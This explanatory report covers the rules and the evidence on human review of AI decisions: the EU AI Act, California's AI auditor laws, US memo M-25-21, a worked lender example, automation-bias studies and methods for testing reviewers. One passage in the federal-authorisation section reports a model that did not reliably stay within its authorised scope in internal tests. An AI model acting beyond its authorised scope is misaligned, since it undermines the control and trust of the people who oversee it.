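An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the conformity assessment either. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and only for the requirements they cover. The certificate creates no such presumption unless the EU publishes the standard's reference for that purpose. Preparing for the audit may still help a software firm build the quality management system it needs under Article 17. A buyer should also read the scope of the certificate, because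 the audit may have covered the team that runs the firm's customer-service chatbot but not the people who build its credit models.

### California's rules for AI auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws on the people who check AI systems. Neither requires companies to have their systems checked. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The auditors may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary.

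The statute supports that description. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one of these organisations to develop or use an AI system, and the state does not endorse any system. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a company with a good audit can still lose.

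The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, an unregistered auditor may not offer, sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Under the independence rules given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous twelve months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. Licensed accountants can satisfy some of these duties by following their profession's standards. Registration does not mean that the state endorses the auditor.

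An audit of this kind could presumably cover human review. A Californian employer that relies on its recruiters' review to stay outside the state's rules on automated decisions might ask an auditor to check whether the recruiters have the necessary knowledge and authority. A rejected candidate could find the report useful, especially the part about missing evidence. But it would describe how the employer's process worked over some period, so she would still need to find out what happened to her own application.

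### Authorisation in US federal agencies

A model that a firm can lawfully sell may still be wrong for a particular buyer. US federal agencies have detailed rules for deciding whether to use one. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets out these rules for the agencies' own use of AI, except in national security systems. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run.

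M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the earlier memorandum also included risk assessments, safeguards for high-impact systems and a waiver process, so these provisions have lasted through one change of administration. OMB could replace M-25-21 too, so an agency should check for a newer version before relying on it.

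The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to things such as credit and housing. If a federal agency used the lender's model to decide on small-business loans, M-25-21 would presume this use to be high-impact. Before using the model, the agency would have to do the following:

- **Test it.** If the software firm keeps the code secret, the agency can send the model test cases and look at the results.
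- **Assess its impact.** The assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when to repeat the exercise.
- **Get a second opinion.** Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system looks for gaps in the assessment.
- **Accept the risk.** A named official sees the second opinion and signs.

The signature is the closest thing in M-25-21 to the board's permission at the lender. Under the memorandum, trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" should accept risks, preferably those who answer for the programme's results. Such an official understands what the loans are for but, like the head of credit, has an interest in the programme meeting its targets. The official must receive the independent reviewer's comments but does not have to follow them.

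Once the model is in use, the agency must also monitor its performance, train the people who use it and, when appropriate, give refused applicants a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

One of the two ways around the requirements is a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more requirements for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that lends to hurricane victims might argue that a full impact assessment would delay emergency loans for weeks. A wish to save money would be a much weaker argument. The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify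 it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

The other exception is for pilots of limited size and duration. The chief AI officer must certify that the pilot may go ahead, and people should be able to opt in or out where possible. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The weakness of waivers is that the official who grants them is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Publishing waivers helps, since journalists and members of Congress can question a bad one. But M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a borrower who was refused a loan could not use the memorandum to overturn that decision just by showing that nobody had signed the risk acceptance.

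AI companies make similar decisions about their own products. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, through a safety evaluation that could block even internal use. It also slowed the release to add testing and then gave a limited set of organisations access first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later in September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision kept a product from the public rather than overturning a particular answer or action, and a reviewer checking answers one at a time would have had no power to make it.

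### One model, three decisions

Suppose the software firm redesigns the lender's model and offers version 4.0 in early 2028, after the duties for credit scoring have started. The firm assesses the model, signs the declaration, adds the CE marking and registers it. The documentation puts the share of wrong refusals at up to 12%.

The lender tries the new version on 1,000 old applications that its underwriters have already decided with care. The model recommends refusing 200 of them, and 16 of those refusals are wrong, or 8%. That is better than the documentation promised. The errors are very unevenly spread, however:

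| Applicants | Recommended refusals | Wrong refusals | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 160 | 6 | About 4% |
| Self-employed | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Total | 200 | 16 | 8% |

Forty files is a small sample, so the true rate for self-employed people could be between about 14% and 40%. Even 14% would be much worse than the result for employees. The board authorises version 4.0 for employees only, for twelve months, on condition that a reviewer reads every refusal before it goes out. Underwriters will decide self-employed people's applications without a score.

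In May, the model recommends refusing a nurse a loan because it has counted one she repaid last year as still open. The reviewer finds the closing statement, vetoes the refusal and grants the loan. The CE marking and the board's permission remain valid and need no change, since 4% of the refusals the model recommends are wrong and occasional errors like this one are to be expected.

The board could also have rejected the model entirely, for example because it had no reviewers to spare. The software firm's declaration would still have been correct, and another lender with more staff could have bought the same version.

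### Relying on the CE marking to refuse someone

The model's CE marking is not a good reason for reviewers to skip the bank statements, though a manager with a long queue might tell them it is. The software firm signed its declaration before the nurse applied, so its assessment cannot have covered her file. The model can also have the marking and still make many mistakes, since the documentation allows for up to 12% of refusals to be wrong.

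The marking should also help reviewers, because a firm that has done its assessment properly has written down what the model is for, how accurate it is and where it performs badly. If that information reaches the reviewers, they can be more suspicious of the model where it is weak. They would lose this benefit if they treated the marking as a reason not to check.

### Counting sign-offs as certification

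The opposite mistake is to treat the reviewers' work as proof that the product meets the legal requirements. Suppose the lender retrains the model on its reviewers' past decisions. If this is a substantial modification, Article 25 of the AI Act makes the lender the provider of the new version, who must carry out the conformity assessment. The head of credit might think the assessment is unnecessary because reviewers have read 24,000 refusals in the past year and corrected the bad ones.

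He has a point about accuracy. Careful reviews of 24,000 refusals by the model's users may well be better evidence of how often it wrongly refuses people than a test by the company that sells it, and the lender should put the results in its technical documentation. But reviewing more refusals would not fill the gaps in their evidence. The reviewers have seen none of the year's 96,000 recommended acceptances, and they haven't examined the training data, tried to break into the system or checked that it keeps proper logs. Most of them wouldn't know how to do those checks, and the lender didn't hire them for that.

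### Reading a veto as a ban on the model

A reviewer may block a refusal because the model has misread a farmer's income. Her veto does not affect the board's permission to use the model, which will score the next farmer the same way, but her colleagues may assume that someone has dealt with the problem.

Reviewers sometimes try to fill this gap themselves by agreeing to veto every refusal of a farmer. This helps the farmers the model would refuse, but not those it would accept on equally unreliable scores. No reviewer sees those acceptances, and some of these farmers will get loans they can't repay. Vetoing every refusal also hides the problem from the board, which may still believe that the model works for farmers. The reviewers should tell the head of credit, who can suspend the model until the board excludes farmers from the model's permission.

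If the board withdraws permission to use the score, that does not decide anyone's application. Refusals already sent remain in effect unless someone reopens them, and staff have to decide the applications that have not been answered without the score.

EU law has one exception, in which losing an authorisation also affects individual results. Under Article 46 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before they have this authorisation, as long as they request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all its results and outputs. Consumer lending is unlikely to qualify for this emergency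 procedure, so a lender that withdraws a model has to decide for itself which past loan refusals to reopen.

### Using a reviewer to excuse an unapproved system

Suppose a team manager at the lender starts pasting bank statements into a general-purpose chatbot and asking it whether to grant each loan. He hasn't asked the board. When the compliance officer objects, the manager replies that a person checks every answer.

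The reviewer's check comes too late for some of the risks, because the applicants' data has already gone to the chatbot's supplier before she sees an answer. She has no test results or known error rate to help her judge the other risks, and nobody has told her which applicants the chatbot tends to get wrong. She might catch an invented salary, but she is unlikely to notice from individual files that the chatbot is harsher on people with foreign names. She also has no authority to accept these risks on the lender's behalf.

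The manager's excuse mostly fails under the rules already described. Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The AI Act lets a provider conclude that a system for a listed use is not high-risk if, for example, it only does preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. Scoring a borrower from her bank statements is profiling. If the lender turns a general-purpose chatbot into a credit-scoring system, Article 25 may make the lender its provider, and the lender would then have to carry out a conformity assessment.

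The manager could fairly say that nobody learns what a tool can do without trying it. The conditions for federal pilots suggest a way to let him try the chatbot. After a named executive has approved the test in writing, the lender could let him run it for four weeks on 50 applications that have already been decided, with the names removed. The reviewer's corrections would help the board decide about the chatbot, and no applicant's outcome would depend on them.

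### How each decision depends on the others

The software firm's assessment covers human oversight only as it relates to the product. Because of Article 14, the firm must check that a reviewer can disregard or reverse the model's output. It can test whether the "block" button works and whether the instructions explain when to use it, but not whether anyone at the lender will press it. The firm's declaration would be no less accurate if the lender gave its reviewers six seconds per file.

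The board has to account for how many reviewers the lender employs and how long they have, because it knows or can find this out and the software firm can't. It depends on the software firm to tell it the model's intended purpose and known limits, since its own test of 1,000 applications may include only three farmers. The reviewers depend on both the board and the firm for the means and time to block a decision.

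Information about vetoes also has to reach the board and the software firm. If reviewers keep vetoing refusals for the same reason, the board may need to narrow its permission and the firm may need to change the model. A large enough change requires a new conformity assessment, and the board then has to review the model again because its permission was for the old version.

The board can explicitly link its permission to human review by attaching conditions, as it did with version 4.0. Without the self-employed applicants, the model recommends about 1,600 refusals a month, which four reviewers can read properly. If two of them leave, the other two can manage only 960, and the remaining 640 refusals no longer meet the board's condition, even though the model has not changed. Unless the lender finds more staff, it has to hold those refusals or ask the board for a different permission. If it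 tells the two remaining reviewers to sign all 1,600, they will have nine minutes for each file instead of fifteen, and the monthly report to the board will still show that a reviewer approved every refusal.

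## Testing whether human review works

The lender's board can't tell from a count of approvals whether its reviewers catch bad refusals. Regulators have a similar problem. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the AI Act requires a person who can really overturn the output, while an inspector can see only procedure, such as a training record. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Polish employment service supports it. The service could have shown an inspector a written power to override that its staff hardly dared to use.

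Researchers have studied the capability itself by looking at reviewers at work and by giving people wrong recommendations on purpose.

### Evidence from real workplaces

The recruitment findings mentioned earlier come from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, for which the regulator talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many of them were probably relying on solely automated decisions, although managers were generally supposed to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and manually choose who advanced.

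In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all of them, but she reads only the green candidates' answers and some of the amber ones, and rejects the red ones after a glance. The employers could not consistently show how they prevented this when applications piled up.

This evidence is limited because the employers volunteered and the ICO says it did not carry out an audit or investigation. The ICO gives no figure for "many", and it didn't test whether the rejected candidates deserved an interview. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most, so the problem could be worse elsewhere, but that is a guess. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

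In the older Polish case, clerks rarely changed the category the algorithm assigned. Some managers discouraged overrides, so the low override rate is weak evidence of how often the algorithm was right.

A study of the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a computer model shows them a risk score for each. A technical fault made some scores wrong, which let researchers compare how staff treated correct and erroneous scores. Staff were less likely to follow the erroneous ones. They also knew what the caller had said, so they could check the score against it, unlike the lender's batch reviewer, who sees only names and scores. Staff could still have made many mistakes, though, and other agencies may have less experienced staff.

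### What people do when the system is wrong

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition under which people make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system missed it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who confirms a system's wrong refusal makes a commission error.

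In a laboratory experiment on knee injuries, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals reviewed the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, with a 14-day break between rounds. The order of the rounds was random. The researchers showed the clinicians examples of the system's mistakes beforehand and warned them not to depend on it completely.

| | Without AI | With AI |
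|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Errors in 8,000 readings | About 1,020 | 290 |
| Average time per scan | 14.0 seconds | 9.4 seconds |

In 132 of the 290 remaining errors (45.5%), the clinician had been right without the AI but then accepted its wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. Bauer quotes the 45.5% as a failure of the kind of oversight the AI Act requires, but leaves out the rise in accuracy. The AI also corrected clinicians 833 times. Automation bias accounts for a large share of the remaining errors partly because the AI had removed so many others.

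The readings in which the AI was wrong are more useful on their own for judging a review. There were about 730 of these, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in roughly two thirds. In about 560 of the 730, the clinician had been right without help, and the AI's mistake changed the answer in about a quarter of those 560.

The researchers also interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they rely too much on the system will probably get the same answer.

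In other medical experiments, reviewers caught a much smaller share of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

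| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was bad. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because people are likely to stop checking after ten perfect answers in a row. However, reviewers of a good model also stop checking for this reason in ordinary use.

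Explanations of an AI's output don't reliably help the people reviewing it. In an experiment reported by the RSNA, a radiologists' society, doctors saw either a "local" explanation, which points to the part of the image behind the AI's diagnosis, or a "global" one, which explains more generally how the system reaches its answers. When the AI was right, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, doctors were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations also made doctors trust the AI sooner, whether or not it was right.

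People can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists did this with AI predictions, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average, although information about the patient did. The paper concludes that unless radiologists learn to use the predictions better, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This advice is of limited use where the law requires a human to decide, as it does for denials of medical care in California.

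Across these experiments, people overcame the AI's mistakes between a fifth and two thirds of the time. The lender can't assume that any rate in that range applies to its loan files, so it has to measure how often its own reviewers overcome the AI's mistakes.

There is also no well-tested remedy. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that existing reviews mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well they work. The knee researchers proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever its output fell in a range where it tended to mislead. They estimated that this would cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they based the estimate on a simulation using the earlier rounds and did not test it in a new round. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding predictions helped when the human was better than the model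 but did harm when the model was better.

### When the recommendation discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of an investment to pay back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" kind included gender and nationality among its inputs, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

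Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some with advice from the fair model and some with advice from the generic one. The researchers told those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Without a model's advice, they had somewhat favoured women. With the generic model's advice, they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. The fair model removed the difference between men and women but not the bias over nationality.

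Participants in a study by Gaudeul and colleagues often ignored the model's recommendation, even though most would have earned significantly more by following it. When the model's grades clearly favoured one applicant, participants picked that person only about 55% of the time. The researchers interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, and not as automation bias.

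These two findings are compatible. A reviewer can disagree with a system nearly half the time and still discriminate in the direction it suggests, because a small influence on every decision adds up. An auditor who counted only disagreements would have overestimated these professionals' independence.

The task was much simpler than a real review. Participants compared a few characteristics of two strangers, with a few euros at stake, and could not read bank statements or phone an applicant. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The lender's list of flags would at least meet that request.

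A US experiment on race, reported in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, had a similar design. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI recommendations and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and details such as their names signalled their race. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias, so this experiment too measures how people respond to advice and provides little evidence of how biased real hiring tools are.

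### Is a human with AI better than either alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples.

Humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). For decisions, as opposed to tasks such as writing or drawing, the difference from the better one was g = −0.27.

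The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When the humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The paper illustrates this with two tasks from a single study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same kind of participants and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
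|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. This explanation is plausible but untested in their data, and the knee experiment doesn't quite fit it. In that experiment, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians (about 91% of readings versus 87%), yet together they reached 96%.

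A negative score means that the combination did worse than the AI alone, which can happen even as the combination's results improve. People judging hotel reviews improved from 55% to 69% with the AI's help. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) infers from the same analysis that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the comparison doesn't show that.

Later work has qualified the average but not overturned it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no clear overall gain or loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 newer papers on generative AI and again found that humans working with AI did better than humans alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. AI agents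 found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Reviewers may do better if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 result and found tentative signs that human–AI combinations did better when participants got such feedback. Explanations were associated with better results when people also received feedback and with worse results when they didn't. In most workplaces, reviewers get little feedback. A lender's reviewers, for example, rarely learn what happened to an applicant.

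These experiments usually count every mistake equally, but a lender or a law may treat some mistakes as more serious than others. If every veto led to a loan, total mistakes among the 2,000 cases fell from 200 to 170 in the month when the lender's reviewers made 120 correct vetoes and 90 mistaken ones. With 130 mistaken vetoes, the total would have risen to 210, so the model alone would have been more accurate. But the number of people wrongly refused would still have fallen from 200 to 80. Whether that reduction justifies 130 bad loans depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which an average effect size does not measure.

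### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a US scholar, takes the argument further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many policies let a government use an algorithm on condition that a human oversees it, but legislators have rarely checked whether people can do this. If they can't, the condition makes matters worse, because it has the "perverse effect of alleviating scrutiny of government algorithms" while leaving their faults in place. An agency can adopt a poor system and avoid the question of whether it should have bought it by pointing to the reviewer.

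Wilson and colleagues similarly criticize sellers and commentators, who they say use the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use green packaging. They recommend asking what effect the human is supposed to have and what evidence there is for that effect.

Green proposes instead that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate for that kind of decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the agency's case. US federal agencies already do some of this, since they must test high-impact AI and assess its impact before using it.

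Human oversight sometimes works. The Allegheny staff resisted bad scores, and the knee clinicians overcame most of the AI's mistakes. Green's proposal is compatible with these successes, because it only requires agencies to find out whether oversight works in their own case. The wide range of experimental results is a good reason to do so.

Another difficulty is that a justification is written before anyone has used the system. The lender might justify a model in good faith, only for an update to make it misread parental leave, and someone would still have to notice the error. Advance approval can also become a formality, as human review can when reviewers approve decisions without examining them.

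The most serious reply is that without the algorithm, staff would decide alone, and on average people do worse without AI than with it. A faulty model with mediocre reviewers may therefore treat applicants better than staff did on their own. Green could answer that a justification should include exactly this comparison, and that accuracy doesn't settle who is accountable when something goes wrong. On balance, he seems right that the evidence should come first. The replies mainly show that the lender also has to keep collecting it.

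### Planting errors in the queue

The most direct test is to give reviewers recommendations that the lender knows to be wrong. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used this design in a hospital setting. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, and half the scans contained at least one false alarm from the software. That many errors in a lender's queue would soon make reviewers suspicious, so the lender needs a more diluted version:

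1. The validation team copies 100 old applications and changes the names and other identifying details.
2. It gives 50 of them a wrong refusal, each with one realistic error, and leaves the other 50 with a correct refusal.
3. Two underwriters who know nothing about the test decide all 100 on the evidence. The team replaces any file on which they disagree with each other or with the intended answer.
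4. The team feeds the files into the ordinary queue over a month, with a block on any letter or payment.
5. Managers tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when or which files.
6. Afterwards the team takes the test files out of the lender's statistics and shows each reviewer what she missed.

Adding 100 test files to 2,000 real ones raises the share of wrong refusals only from 10% to about 12%. Reviewers spend about 25 hours on the test files, at fifteen minutes a file. The last step also gives reviewers feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

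Suppose they block 30 of the 50 wrong refusals. The catch rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Another 50 files would probably have given a slightly different result, so the team should also work out a 95% interval. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of files n, and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 50, this gives (0.638 ± 0.141) ÷ 1.077, or about 46% to 72%. If 200 of the month's real refusals are wrong and reviewers catch them at the same rate, they will miss about 80, or between about 55 and 108 given the interval.

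That interval is narrow enough to rule out both excellent review and pure rubber-stamping, but not much else. If the board had required a catch rate of at least 50%, it could not be sure that the reviewers had met it. Suppose the lender trains the reviewers and they block 35 of 50 in the next test. The new interval runs from 56% to 81% and overlaps heavily with the old one, so the training may have done nothing. Four monthly tests with the same result as the first, 120 blocked out of 200 in total, would narrow the interval to between 53% and 67%.

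The test is even less precise for individual reviewers. If a reviewer blocks six of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true blocking rate runs from 31% to 83%, so a manager who ranked the team on these scores would mostly be measuring chance.

The test includes correct refusals because a reviewer who blocked every file would otherwise score 100%. If the reviewers wrongly block 3 of those 50, or 6%, then at that rate they would block about 108 of the 1,800 correct refusals in a real month.

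The overall rate also depends on which errors the team plants:

| Error | Planted | Blocked | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Parental leave misread | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Seasonal income, outside the model's intended use | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 60% |

If the team had planted only mistyped figures, its report to the board would have shown a very high catch rate. If half of the real wrong refusals involve parental leave, 30% involve seasonal income and 20% involve mistyped figures, the same reviewers would catch about 52% of them. Each type had few planted errors, but the difference between catching 19 of 20 and 3 of 15 is too large to attribute to chance.

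Tests with planted errors can't show how reviewers handle a fault that the validation team hasn't thought of. They also miss a bias that builds up over many decisions, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where no single choice was clearly wrong. To detect such a bias, the team could give matched loan files to two groups of reviewers, one with the recommendation "refuse" and the other with "accept", and compare how many loans each group grants. The difference measures how much the recommendation influences their decisions.

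### Time and reasons

Review time is the easiest measure to collect because the software already records it, but the average can mislead. A reviewer who spends 29 minutes on each of 50 files and one minute on each of 50 others averages 15 minutes, the same as a colleague who reads every file properly. The lender should look instead at how many files reviewers close faster than anyone could read them, and whether that number rises late in the day or when the queue is long.

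Review time is an imperfect measure of a review's quality. The knee clinicians read scans faster with the AI and made fewer mistakes, and a long recorded time can include breaks. It may help to record what reviewers checked as well. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based selection of job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. The lender's software could count how often reviewers opened the payslips before they confirmed a refusal, although reviewers could still open them without reading them.

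Each quarter, an auditor from outside the team could also check the written reasons for 50 randomly chosen confirmed refusals. Each set of reasons should include at least one true fact from the file that was not in the model's output. Identical text across many files needs an explanation, although applicants with the same problem can receive the same reasons.

A reviewer can give good reasons for a bad decision. She may decide from the score and then search the bank statements for support, and her note will look thorough. The software saves her provisional view before showing her the score, so an auditor can see how often she changed her mind and in which direction.

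### Agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers separately reach different answers on the same file, the applicant's result depends on who reviews it. The lender can test for this by sending each of 100 files to two reviewers, neither of whom sees the other's answer.

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 refusals and each blocks ten, with only four in common. They agree on those four and on the 84 that both confirm, so they agree in 88% of cases. But two people who each blocked 10% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), because both would confirm most refusals. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been: (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so these two reviewers don't agree very much about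 which refusals to block.

High agreement between reviewers does not prove that they are right. Two reviewers can agree perfectly because both confirm everything, or because both misunderstand the policy on parental leave in the same way. The files on which they disagree are often more useful than the agreement score. If eight of 12 such files involve irregular income, the lending policy is probably unclear about it.

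### Appeals and later outcomes

Appeals provide real examples of mistakes rather than invented ones. Suppose the lender refuses 1,790 people in a month, 90 of them appeal, and 18 win. The lender should count separately the people who won by sending new evidence and those who won on documents already in the file. If 12 are in the second group, reviewers missed evidence they already had in those 12 cases.

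The 18 successful appeals don't show how many other applicants were wrongly refused. If 80 of the month's refusals were wrong, at least 62 people were wrongly refused and never had the decision corrected, mostly because they didn't appeal. Those who do appeal are probably more confident and better at writing letters. A manager could also improve this measure by making the appeal form hard to find, which would reduce the number of appeals. The person who hears appeals can defer to the model or to the first reviewer as easily as anyone else.

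The lender can also check whether people who got a loan after a reviewer vetoed their refusal repay it, though this takes years. If many default, the reviewers may be too generous. This check can't show whether reviewers are too strict, because the people whose refusals they confirmed never received a loan to repay.

### Putting the results together

Each measure is fairly easy to misread alone. Together they can suggest where the trouble lies:

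| Result | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Few planted errors caught, very short reviews | Too many files per reviewer | The workload and who set it |
| Few caught, long reviews, careful reasons | Reviewers lack information or training | Which types of error they miss |
| Many caught, but many appeals won on documents already in the file | The planted errors were too easy, or reviewers recognised the tests | Use mistakes found on appeal in the next test |
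| Many caught, low agreement between reviewers | An unclear policy, or one weak reviewer | The files on which they disagreed |
| Many caught, but many correct refusals blocked too | Reviewers block whenever they are unsure | Their reasons for the mistaken vetoes |

Someone outside the credit department should run these checks and send the results to the board, because a manager who answers for the reviewers' performance has a reason to plant errors that are easy to catch. If the catch rate is poor, the board can give reviewers more time, limit what the model may do, or stop using it. The board should decide beforehand which results would lead to each step, because after a bad result someone can argue that 50 files is a small sample.
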